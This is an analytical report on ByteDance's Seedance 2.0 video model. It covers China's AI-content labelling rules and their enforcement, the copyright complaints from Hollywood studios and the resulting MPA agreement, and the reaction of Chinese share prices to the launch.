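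A user who uploads the clip must declare that AI made it and use Douyin's labelling tool. Douyin must check the metadata and, depending on what it finds, put one of three notices next to the video.

| What Douyin finds | What its notice must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The video is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | The video may be AI-generated |
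| Neither, but an explicit label or other signs of AI | Douyin suspects that the video is AI-generated |

In all three cases, Douyin adds its own name or code and another reference number to the metadata. An investigator can then see which service made the clip and which platform distributed it. If someone later posts the file on WeChat, WeChat has to make the same checks.

The system works best when the file stays intact. If a user uploads a cropped screen recording with neither label and doesn't mention AI, Douyin depends on software to detect traces of AI generation. If the software finds none, the video of the burning warehouse appears without any notice. ByteDance owns both Douyin and Jimeng and could compare uploads with Jimeng's records, but the labelling measures don't require this.

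App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents before accepting it.

### Enforcement around the launch

On 12 February, the day ByteDance officially announced Seedance 2.0, the CAC reported that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI monthly") describes the five groups of examples that the regulator published:

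- invented stories, such as a dog saving a baby at a railway station;
- fake videos of athletes, actors and other public figures, including New Year greetings for sale;
- fabricated scenes of fires;
- violent or vulgar versions of children's characters, such as a pregnant Ultraman;
- software, services and instructions for removing AI labels.

None of the examples mentions Seedance. The last group includes a tool that removes watermarks from pictures made with Doubao, but the penalties were for the people promoting it, not for ByteDance.

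On the same day, the CAC announced a month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. Besides AI, its targets included displays of wealth, according to MLex's *China launches one-month digital clean-up ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026), and posts that stoked fears about marriage or having children, according to AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026).

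The timing was probably a coincidence. The CAC could hardly have investigated more than 13,000 accounts in the five days after testing began on Jimeng, and it had also run clean-up campaigns before earlier Spring Festivals. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called the February action the first major one disclosed since labelling became compulsory. But in November 2025 the CAC had already issued warnings and had apps removed from stores over missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The CAC may still have chosen the date of its announcement with Seedance in mind, but there is no evidence that it did.

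Seedance had a clearer influence on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform also known as RedNote. On 13 February, the platform announced that it would show unlabelled AI posts to fewer people. Dou (2026), in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*, linked the decision to realistic Seedance videos and complaints about imitations of public figures. Xiaohongshu would also add labels itself when it detected undeclared AI content, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). The announcement came a day after the CAC's, so pressure from the regulator probably contributed too.

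### The action against ByteDance products

On 28 April the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: Jimeng, the video editor Jianying, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

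The reports of the CAC's statement don't mention Seedance 2.0 or explain whether explicit labels, implicit labels or both were missing. Jimeng and Jianying both offer the model, so its videos may have been among those without proper labels. But the two products also have other AI functions, and Maoxiang's inclusion suggests the problem extended beyond one video model.

The interim measures allow officials to suspend a service in serious cases, but the CAC didn't announce any suspension. ByteDance released two more Seedance models that summer. The action publicly embarrassed the company and presumably forced it to improve its labels, but it didn't keep the model off the market.

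### Wider enforcement and new rules later in 2026

Official figures show that enforcement continued throughout the year, though each announcement covers different offences.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Main targets | Accounts penalised | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 |
| Early March | Low-quality AI content, misinformation and illegal activity | Nearly 40,000 | 708,000 |
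| 3 May | News posts without sources, missing AI labels and other faults | Over 98,000 | Not given |
| 12 May | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos | Over 68,000 | Over 520,000 |
| 2 September | Misuse of AI | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million |

The March figures come from the OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026). The May figures come from Li's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) and from Yicai Global (2026), whose figures cover the period since January. The September figures come from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Some of the campaigns probably overlap, so adding up the figures would count some accounts twice. The later campaign also had broader targets, and platforms had improved their detection software, so the tenfold rise in removed items between February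 and September doesn't show that misuse grew tenfold.

The September campaign also dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. According to the CAC, Douyin and other platforms had expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, while Doubao and other AI services had tightened their checks on training material and output. In March the CAC had told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. According to Digital Policy Alert, it confirmed in July that short-video platforms had acted on a labelling policy from May.

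Altered versions of classic works were another target. By early March, WeChat and Douyin had removed thousands of AI videos that distorted classic literature, cartoon characters or celebrities, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Content on Chinese Platforms Causes Harm and Triggers Regulatory Crackdown* (2026). Labelling the videos as AI-generated wouldn't have solved the problem with many of them, because a violent version of a favourite cartoon may upset a child just as much with a label.

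China's first departmental regulation specifically for short dramas took effect on 1 September, as Wu (2026) reported in *From wild growth to tech-driven growth in China's AI short drama industry*. The regulation sorts dramas into three classes by budget, subject and other factors, and has a system of public registration and distribution permits, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) ("China's new rules from September"). It also bans 11 kinds of content, including distortions of ethnic history and slander of traditional Chinese culture.

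Every episode of a drama made with AI must now have a conspicuous notice, so viewers who start in the middle of a series will see one too. The notices add little to production costs, but registration and permits could delay producers who use AI to save time. The rule affects most of the industry because AI productions make up nearly all new short dramas.

China has also introduced rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, HKCNA reported. Judging by their name, they matter more for chat characters like Maoxiang's than for ordinary video clips.

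### Promotion and control

The Chinese state promotes models like Seedance 2.0 while policing what people make with them. State newspapers were praising the model in the same week that the CAC announced its campaign against unlabelled AI content. The amended Cybersecurity Law likewise combines support for AI research, training data and computing power, set out in its new Article 20, with calls for stronger risk monitoring and security oversight, according to the National Law Review.

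The aim of building a strong AI industry is often compatible with the aim of letting viewers know which videos are real. Most of the penalties in 2026 fell on people who posted deceptive content, and the April action required ByteDance to fix its labels but not to withdraw its products. Clear labels may help the industry if they make the public more willing to accept AI videos.

The state controls more than deception, so even a clearly labelled satire could be illegal if officials decided that it harmed the country's image. Services must review prompts and finished clips and can face penalties themselves, which gives them a reason to refuse anything doubtful. This limits what film-makers can do with Seedance 2.0 in China. The available figures count removals and penalties, but not the prompts that services refuse or the ideas that users never try.

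### How well the labels work

In the labelling system's first four months, Doubao, DeepSeek and other AI services labelled more than 150 billion items, and social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The first figure includes text and other material that users may never have posted, so the gap between the two doesn't show that platforms missed the rest.

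There is less evidence about the effect on viewers. According to Xinhua, a state news agency, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. Xinhua doesn't explain how they measured this. The increase could have other causes, such as more convincing fakes. People who become more sceptical may also doubt real videos.

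The researchers also said that in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, the time needed to trace those responsible fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. This is plausible if the files still had their implicit labels, which identify the service and the clip. But this is only one investigation, and tracing would be harder if someone had removed the metadata.

Xinhua's reporters easily found sellers offering to remove AI labels. Basic tools cost 9.9 yuan, less than the launch price of a fifteen-second Seedance clip, while custom services cost thousands. Sellers have moved on from cropping to deleting metadata, converting files several times and reposting them on other platforms. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing centre told Xinhua that changing a file's format can be enough to get it past another platform's checks, because platforms have different standards and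 detection software.

The labels therefore work best when users are careless or honest, and leave the file unchanged or declare that they used AI. Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, and old friends phoned to ask for loans. He thought nobody would have believed it a month later, when the labelling rules were in force. He is probably right about a joke like his, but a swindler would have good reason to pay 9.9 yuan to remove the label.

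The labelling measures prohibit removing labels and supplying tools to remove them. In February the CAC reported action against shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo that sold such tools, and the platforms took down the products. Experts told Xinhua that the penalties for breaking the labelling rules still needed to be clearer. The April action against ByteDance didn't clarify them, because the CAC never disclosed the penalties in that case.

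## Copyright complaints and the delayed release abroad

By 20 February 2026, eight days after the official launch, five Hollywood studios and their trade association had sent ByteDance legal letters about Seedance 2.0. They accused the company of training the model on their films and letting it reproduce their characters. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, paused the release abroad in mid-March, and resumed it later that month with new restrictions. In August it signed an agreement with the trade association. As of early December, no studio appears to have sued over the model.

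### Who complained and what they demanded

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) complained first, on the day of the launch. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said the service had used American works without permission "on a massive scale" in "a single day", but some of the best-known clips, including the Pitt and Cruise fight, came from the test that began five days before the launch.

Most of the later complaints were cease-and-desist letters. Such a letter tells the recipient to stop doing something and often threatens a lawsuit, but it has no legal force of its own.

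| Date in 2026 | Sender | Main complaint | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | MPA (statement) | Mass use of American works without meaningful safeguards | Stop immediately |
| 13 February | Disney | Training on its works, and copies of characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader | Block its characters |
| 13 February | SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union (statement) | Use of members' voices and faces without consent | End the violations |
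| By 16 February | Paramount | Training on its works, and output resembling *South Park*, *Star Trek* and *The Godfather* | Stop both uses and remove existing copies |
| 17 February | Warner Bros. | Copies of Superman, Batman and *Game of Thrones* characters | Block its characters |
| 17 February | Netflix | Copies of *Squid Game*, *Stranger Things* and other series | Four steps within three working days |
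| 20 February | MPA (letter) | Infringement by ByteDance itself, not just by users | List the steps taken, in writing, by 27 February |
| 17 March | US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch | Release without licences or safeguards | Shut the model down |

Sony also sent a letter, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The Motion Picture Association had never before sent a cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company.

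Disney's lawyer accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab" and of treating Disney's characters like "free public domain clip art", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Netflix used almost the same clip-art phrase four days later. It went further by threatening "immediate litigation", according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Netflix told ByteDance to stop generating output, remove infringing clips, identify every infringement and cut off other companies' access to the model.

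In its letter, Warner Bros. reminded ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who used to have the same job at the studio, that he had spent years protecting its characters. It also called ByteDance's promise of safeguards "a promising indication" that the two companies could settle the dispute between themselves, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, 'Game of Thrones'*.

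In Japan, the concern was mainly about anime characters. Kimi Onoda, a government minister, announced on 13 February that officials would look into the matter and contact ByteDance. On 26 February she confirmed that they had asked the company to adjust the model, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

The senators' letter, published in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), contains some doubtful details. It dates the Pitt and Cruise fight to the first 24 hours after the 12 February launch, but Robinson had posted it a day or two before the launch. It also repeats a creator's claim to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. At Volcano Engine's March price, nine cents would buy about two thirds of a second of video, though the creator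 may have paid a lower rate in Jimeng points.

### ByteDance's reply

On 15 and 16 February, ByteDance told news organisations that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against misuse "by users". According to Ynet, it also said the disputed clips came from pre-launch testing. That is probably true of many early clips, but it's a weak defence because ByteDance ran the test and chose the participants.

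Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, announced on Weibo on 15 February that Seedance 2.0 would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters, according to Caixin. ByteDance's statements to foreign media didn't include this detail, and in March the European Commission (2026) noted that the company still hadn't explained what it would change.

The studios objected to the words "by users". The MPA replied that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it "without guardrails" and distributed the copies (letter quoted in Davies, *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*). Warner Bros. asked why ByteDance hadn't included safeguards from the start if it could add them so quickly.

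### Copying films to train the model

The letters combine different legal claims, and ByteDance could win on one and lose on another. The first is about training. Engineers have to copy a film to train a model on it, and the studios argue that copying without permission is illegal whatever the model later produces.

Paramount called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained on its works, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*. The output supports this, because a model that can draw SpongeBob from a written prompt was almost certainly trained on pictures of him. But those pictures could have come from trailers, fan videos or toy advertisements, so the output doesn't show that ByteDance copied whole episodes. If the user uploaded a picture of SpongeBob, the clip is much weaker evidence of such training.

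In an American court, ByteDance would probably rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. ByteDance could argue that the model learns general patterns, such as how a coat moves in the wind, and that nobody would watch its clips instead of the original film.

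Netflix rejected this defence in advance. Its litigation director wrote that fair use doesn't cover copying "to create a competing commercial product, especially one that regurgitates the original", as quoted in Briefly's *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*. The studios also have evidence that AI companies will pay for licences. In December 2025, Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in Sora and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. The deal helps them argue that unlicensed copying costs them income, but it is better evidence of a market for characters in finished videos than of one for training footage.

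### Producing recognisable characters

Copyright covers distinctive characters as well as the films they appear in. A new scene with Darth Vader can therefore infringe even if it copies no frames from *Star Wars*. General ideas aren't protected, so a user can ask for a masked villain in a space opera, as long as the result doesn't look too much like Vader.

It is harder to say who made the copy, because the user chooses the character but ByteDance's servers generate the video. Warner Bros. argued that users "are not the ones at the root cause", because ByteDance had made a "deliberate design choice" to supply a model that could already depict the characters.

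ByteDance could cite the US Supreme Court's 1984 ruling that Sony wasn't responsible for illegal copying by owners of its Betamax video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Seedance has many lawful uses too, but ByteDance runs the model itself and can refuse a prompt, whereas Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it. In its letter, Netflix also accused ByteDance of promoting infringing clips, saying an official BytePlus account used *Bridgerton* hashtags to advertise videos that copied the series, including a particular silver gown. If so, ByteDance can hardly blame its users for those posts.

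Disney's claim that the model contains a "pirated library" of characters is less convincing if taken literally. A trained network consists of numbers, and ByteDance would say that its model stores no films. Getty Images largely lost a British case against the image-model developer Stability AI in November 2025, partly because the judge found that the model didn't store copies of Getty's pictures. Gizmodo's *Disney Sends ByteDance an AI Trophy* lists that case among several earlier disputes of this kind. However, a clip of Spider-Man can infringe copyright even if the model that made it doesn't count as a copy.

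Fair use could protect some clips. A parody of *Game of Thrones* has a better chance than an alternative ending that simply uses its characters.

### Using actors' faces and voices

Copyright doesn't protect a person's face or voice. Paramount can object to a copy of the hero of *Mission: Impossible*, but it doesn't own Tom Cruise's appearance. American performers rely mainly on state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their identity.

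SAG-AFTRA said the imitations reduce performers' ability to earn a living and accused ByteDance of ignoring "basic principles of consent", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. A court would have to consider each use separately, and the outcome could differ from state to state. Robinson could defend his clip as free speech because it was a joke and he did not charge viewers. The performers have a stronger argument that ByteDance's use was commercial, since it sells the service that made the clip, but the company would reply that Robinson chose the actors.

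Sixth Tone reported that Stephen Chow's agent had asked about AI-generated fight scenes. Under the consent rule in China's Civil Code, Chow has a strong claim over his face unless an exception applies. If a clip also copies a scene from one of his films, the copyright claim belongs to the film's owner, who may not be Chow.

### Suing over a model developed in China

ByteDance has American offices, customers and income that a court could reach, so The Decoder was too pessimistic about the company when it wrote that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company "may be nearly impossible".

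The training claim would be the hardest to bring in the United States. American copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying that takes place entirely in another country, and ByteDance hasn't said where it collected its footage or trained the model. Getty dropped a similar claim in Britain because it couldn't show that the training had taken place there. Claims about the clips are easier to bring, since users can generate and watch them in the United States.

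Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have already sued another Chinese developer, MiniMax, in the United States. A studio could also sue in China. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service responsible for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman but awarded only 10,000 yuan. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which may be why Disney's letter called ByteDance's conduct "willful".

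### Do the complaints go too far?

Gizmodo treated the letters as a ritual that follows every impressive AI release, and joked that Disney had in effect given ByteDance a trophy. The letters added to the publicity, but they can also work. After Disney sent letters to Character.AI and Google in 2025, Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters and Google reportedly removed dozens of AI videos.

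Some of the demands are much broader than the harm. The senators wanted ByteDance to shut down the whole model, which would also stop uses that copy nobody's film, such as a lamp advertisement or a short drama with invented characters. Taken literally, Netflix's demand to "cease generative output" would do the same, though Netflix presumably meant output based on its own works. Blocking protected characters is a more proportionate remedy, and Li's announcement suggests that ByteDance could do this within days.

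Others dispute that training is theft. In an open letter published by Creative Commons, artists who use generative AI argued that all artists build on earlier ideas and genres. The letter isn't about Seedance, and its signatories say they have no interest in using AI to "exploitatively replicate existing works". Their argument therefore offers some support for training on existing films, but not for making clips that simply copy characters such as Spider-Man.

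The rights holders' best argument is that Seedance took away their control. A studio that spends years developing a character can normally decide who uses it, in what kind of story and for how much money, but Seedance let strangers make those decisions. The argument about jobs is less precise. The Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright holders, pointed out that the American creative economy employs almost 11.6 million people, but this is the size of the industry, not the number of jobs the model threatens.

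The Copyright Alliance also blamed "foreign bad actors", and the senators criticised the Chinese government as well. But the behaviour they described isn't unique to Chinese companies. Warner Bros. described a familiar pattern in which AI companies attract attention with infringing clips, then add safeguards when lawyers get involved. OpenAI has done this more than once, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

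### The pause and the release abroad

The complaints may have first delayed the model's release to businesses. ByteDance had planned to open the API on 24 February, and The Decoder reported rumours that it had postponed the opening to add safeguards. Volcano Engine published prices on 4 March, but only for mainland China.

On 16 March, sources close to ByteDance confirmed to Caixin that the company had paused the global release because of the copyright disputes. ByteDance didn't comment. The senators published their letter the next day and accused the company of "introducing Seedance 2.0 into American markets", though it hadn't officially released the model there yet. Americans had mostly seen the model's clips on social media.

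After a short pause, CapCut began offering the model abroad in late March. During the spring, it became available to paying users in the United States, Japan, some European countries, Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Japan's inclusion suggests that its government's request for changes didn't keep the model out for long.

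CapCut blocked uploads of copyrighted characters as well as real faces. American users could also get the model from other companies, including Higgsfield. By August, TikTok and the joint venture that runs it in the United States were among those offering ByteDance's video and image models.

### The August agreement and the position in December

On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding covering Seedance and the image model Seedream. Such memoranda set out shared intentions and often aren't legally binding. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which describes a "shared framework" for keeping strong safeguards on both models. Rivkin, who in February had accused ByteDance of ignoring the law, now praised months of "constructive engagement".

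The MPA and ByteDance didn't release the specific terms of their agreement, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. ByteDance said its newer models had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) called the agreement "an unlikely AI truce". "Truce" is a fair description, because the announcement deals with what the models produce and leaves the argument about training unresolved. It mentions no payment, no licence to use the studios' characters and no promise to remove their films from the training data. It also doesn't say that the studios have given up their right to sue. Actors and Japanese animation companies have separate claims, and neither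 SAG-AFTRA nor the Japanese government took part in the announcement.

No studio appears to have licensed its characters for Seedance by early December. In the most relevant lawsuit, YouTube creators accuse ByteDance of illegally collecting millions of YouTube videos to train its video models. On 2 October the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Her ruling lets the claims go forward but does not decide whether they are true.

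MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, another ByteDance model, as an example of the models at issue, but doesn't mention Seedance. The case could still matter for Seedance if ByteDance used the same footage for both. Because the creators also object to how ByteDance obtained the videos, a fair use defence may not defeat the suit. If the case continues, ByteDance may have to show the creators' lawyers how it collected its training footage, which it has kept secret.

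## How Chinese stock markets reacted

ByteDance isn't listed on a stock exchange, so investors bought shares in other Chinese companies that they expected to profit from Seedance 2.0. On Monday 9 February, the first trading day after testing began, the online publisher COL Group rose 20%, while Shanghai Film and the game maker Perfect World each rose about 10%. Some film shares had already climbed steeply before the test, and several fell sharply after the Lunar New Year holiday.

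### What investors bought

Brokers supplied much of the reasoning behind the market reaction. On Sunday 8 February, Fang Guangzhao, an analyst at Kaiyuan Securities, wrote in *《异环》三测及字节 AI 视频模型惊艳，继续布局游戏/多模态 AI 应用* (2026) that the model might be the "singularity" moment for AI film and television. He expected it to make short dramas much cheaper to produce, and thought companies with story rights or large audiences would benefit most. He recommended Shanghai Film and China Literature, and named COL among the other likely winners.

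COL, China Literature and iReader publish online novels, and cheap video lets them adapt stories that weren't worth filming before. COL also sells short dramas abroad, so it could save on production. Shanghai Film had a partnership with Dreamina to develop AI animation, according to Bamboo Works' *The next creative frontier*. Game makers need trailers and story scenes. Companies with large archives, such as the picture library Visual China, could hope to license those archives as training data.

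### Why 20% and 10% can mean the same thing

Chinese exchanges limit how far a share can move from its previous closing price in one day. The limit is usually 10% on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and 20% on ChiNext, a Shenzhen board for younger companies. COL trades on ChiNext, while Shanghai Film and Perfect World trade on the main boards. All three rose about as far as the rules allowed, so COL's larger gain doesn't show that investors were keener on it.

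A share at its daily limit can still change hands, but nobody can pay more for it that day. Buyers who can't find a seller often try again the next morning, so the price can take several days to reflect a piece of news. Hong Kong has no daily limit. China Literature rose more than 9% there on Monday morning before slipping back slightly, according to Stock News' *CHINA LIT Shares Surge Over 9% as ByteDance's AI Video Model Impresses*. Its rise gives some idea of what investors would pay for a company that owns stories if there were no limit, though China Literature is a different company with different shareholders.

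### From Monday to the holiday

The rally continued on Tuesday 10 February, when COL and the film company Enlight Media both closed 20% higher (Samonte, 2026, *China Stocks Gain as Media Shares Rally*). An index of media shares gained 4.2% and an index of film and television shares gained 9.3%, while the CSI 300, which tracks 300 large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, gained only 0.11% (Business Recorder, 2026, *China stocks close higher as gains in communications sector outweigh property losses*).

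COL and iReader shares diverged from Wednesday 11 February. Two rises of 20% would have taken COL from 29.40 yuan to 42.34, but it closed the week at 36.30, about 14% below that level. iReader rose 61.11% over the week, the most possible in five days with a 10% daily limit once prices are rounded, so it must have closed at its limit every day.

The table shows changes over the whole of the last week before the holiday. The figures come from Fang's next weekly report, *节后继续聚焦 AI入口商业化、重磅新游及长青游戏* (2026), or from the closing prices in his two reports.

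| Company | Main business | Daily limit | Change, 9–13 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| iReader | Online novels | 10% | +61.1% |
| Jetsen | Film and television rights | 20% | +36.3% |
| Enlight Media | Films, including animation | 20% | +33.0% |
| COL Group | Online novels and short dramas | 20% | +23.5% |
| China Literature | Online novels | None | +14.8% |
| Visual China | Picture library | 10% | +14.5% |
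| Perfect World | Games | 10% | +9.5% |
| Huace | Television dramas | 20% | +5.8% |
| Jinyi | Cinemas | 10% | −7.0% |
| CSI 300 index | 300 large companies | – | +0.4% |

### How far the rise exceeded the market's

The CSI 300 rose 1.4% on Monday, IBTimes UK reported. A simple way to estimate the effect of news on a share is to subtract the market's movement:

$$A = R - \beta M$$

- $R$ is the share's rise.
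- $M$ is the market's rise.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the share normally responds to the market.
- $A$ is the rise that the market doesn't explain.

If COL normally moves in line with the market, $\beta$ is 1 and $A$ is 20 − 1.4 = 18.6 percentage points. If it normally moves twice as much, $A$ is 17.2 points. The estimate depends little on $\beta$ and much more on the assumption that COL had no other reason to rise that day. The limit also cut the rise short, so 18.6 points may understate what buyers were willing to pay on Monday, though Friday's lower price suggests that some of them had been too enthusiastic. Over the whole week, COL beat the index by 23.1 points.

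IBTimes UK attributed Monday's rise in the index to media and technology shares. Media shares can't have contributed much, since the index barely moved when they rose sharply on Tuesday. Business Recorder linked a rebound in Chinese shares to rises in the United States and Japan.

### What else was pushing shares up

Hengdian Entertainment, which runs cinemas and invests in films, is the clearest case of a rise that began before Seedance 2.0. On 4 February, Hengdian told investors that its shares had hit their daily upper limit on four trading days in a row, from 29 January to 3 February. By 9 February they had gained 83.98% in ten trading days, while the Shanghai index fell 0.23%. Only the last of those ten days came after the test began, and the shares could have risen at most 10% that day, so at least 67 percentage points of the gain came earlier.

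In a filing dated 10 February, Hengdian warned of "irrational" speculation and said its share price had moved far from its fundamentals. The shares traded at about 230 times annual earnings, against 50 times for the media industry, and the company expected a loss for the last quarter of 2025. It also said that no fashionable market theme applied to it, which would rule out AI video.

Other cinema and film shares had been rising too. Zheng Lei of Pacific Securities reported in *春节传媒行业曝光度提升，海外 Anthropic Cowork 和插件发布* (2026) that by 6 February, the day before the test, Omnijoi was up 175% since the start of the year and Bona 68%. Investors were looking forward to the Lunar New Year holiday, the most important season for Chinese cinemas. Zheng counted eight films scheduled for release and found more advance interest from cinemagoers than in 2023 or 2024. Zhu Zhu (2026) of Huaxin Securities recommended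 Hengdian, Bona and Wanda on 8 February, mainly because they had invested in holiday films such as the racing comedy *Pegasus 3*.

Ticket sales for the holiday opened on 9 February, the day of the Seedance rally. They passed 100 million yuan by the following afternoon, according to Stock News' *MAOYAN ENT Shares Surge Over 4% in Late Trading* (2026). iTiger's *Seedance 2.0 Ignites Multimodal AI Trend, Enabling Mass Content Production* reported that Galaxy Securities advised clients to look at film producers and cinema chains because it expected both good holiday takings and long-term benefits from AI video. Investors who bought Enlight that week could have done so for either reason or both.

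Some companies also had their own news. Perfect World had begun a popular test of its game *Neverness to Everness* on 4 February, and Fang recommended the shares because of that game, not Seedance. Game shares overall fell 2% in the week of the rally, so the test probably explains much of Perfect World's rise. iReader had just introduced PopoMint, a tool for making AI dramas from its collection of more than 10,000 works. The tool made iReader a more obvious choice for anyone betting on AI drama, but investors might have bought the shares even without Seedance's release.

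Investors had favoured COL as an AI stock for weeks. Its shares rose 53.90% between 5 and 14 January, when COL warned of possible irrational trading and denied having any business in GEO, marketing that tries to get brands mentioned in chatbots' answers. The shares traded at 57 times net assets, compared with 1.63 times for its industry. COL also expected a loss of 580 to 700 million yuan for 2025 because it was spending heavily to promote its short dramas abroad. Its market value still rose by about 5 billion yuan in the week of the rally.

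Even so, Seedance was probably the main cause of the jump in publishing shares. Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) reported that COL and iReader both hit their limits on the first trading day after the test began. Holiday films can't explain why online publishers rose so much. If they had driven the whole rally, cinema chains should have led it, but Jinyi fell 7% over the week. Hengdian isn't among the ten biggest risers or fallers on Fang's list, so its change was between −5.8% and +10.1%. The model added at most a little to the rise in cinema shares, which was already well advanced.

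### The fall after the holiday

Mainland markets closed after 13 February and reopened on Tuesday 24 February. While they were closed, Seedance 2.0 helped create visuals for several acts in the New Year television gala, and Hollywood studios sent ByteDance legal letters. On the first day back, Hengdian, Bona, Omnijoi and Enlight fell by 10% to 20%, according to Caixin's *China's Lunar New Year Box Office Plunges 40%* (2026).

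Hengdian and Bona trade on the main boards, so the price limit stopped them from falling more than 10% that day. Hengdian reported that over 24 and 25 February its shares fell more than 20 percentage points further than the market, so they must have fallen by close to the limit on both days.

Caixin blamed weak holiday box office takings, which fell 40% from the previous year to 5.75 billion yuan. Analysts had forecast 7.5 to 8 billion. According to Wanlian Securities' *2026 年春节档票房回落，档期内马太效应加剧* (2026), cinemas put on a record number of screenings, but attendance fell from 190 million to 120 million, and on average more than three quarters of the seats were empty. Wanlian attributed the result partly to a shortage of strong new films and didn't mention competition from AI video.

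The rise in the wider market supports this explanation. Bloomberg's *Chinese Stocks Gain After Holiday on Tariff Relief, AI Buzz* (2026) reported that the CSI 300 gained 1% on 24 February, helped by optimism about Chinese technology and lower American tariffs. Investors hadn't turned against AI. The studios' letters could have worried some of them, but a copyright dispute between Hollywood and ByteDance gave them little reason to sell Chinese cinema chains. The falls of 24 February are therefore poor evidence that investors had changed their minds about Seedance.

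### Who gains from cheaper video

The brokers based their case on falling costs. Longport's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* put the theoretical cost of generating a 90-minute film at about 1,800 yuan. With older models, users threw away about 80% of the clips, which would raise the cost to 9,000 yuan. If 90% of Seedance's clips were usable, as some early users reported, the film would cost 2,000 yuan.

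These figures were too optimistic. At the price Volcano Engine published in March, 90 minutes cost about 5,100 yuan, not counting discarded clips, and ByteDance's own ratings imply that at most 84% of text-to-video clips were usable on every quality. But even several times that sum is small compared with the cost of actors, sets and a film crew. Brokers were right that the model would make production much cheaper, though some exaggerated. For example, the title of Zhu's report of 11 February, *Seedance2.0 推动 AIGC 进入卡尔达肖夫指数* (2026), refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

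Lower costs don't necessarily mean higher profits, because competitors get the same savings. Suppose a producer makes a live-action drama for 450,000 yuan and sells it for 500,000, a profit of 50,000. If AI cuts the cost by three quarters and the price stays the same, the profit rises to about 390,000. But if other producers respond to that margin by making dramas that push the price down to 150,000 yuan, the profit falls to less than 40,000, lower than before AI.

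The first AI hit of the new year supports both views. A comic fantasy based on *Journey to the West* was viewed more than 100 million times within 35 hours of its release on New Year's Eve. According to Fang, ten people made it in 20 days with their own software and spent 100,000 yuan on computing. Its success showed that cheap AI dramas could attract huge audiences and that a team of ten could compete with listed companies for those viewers.

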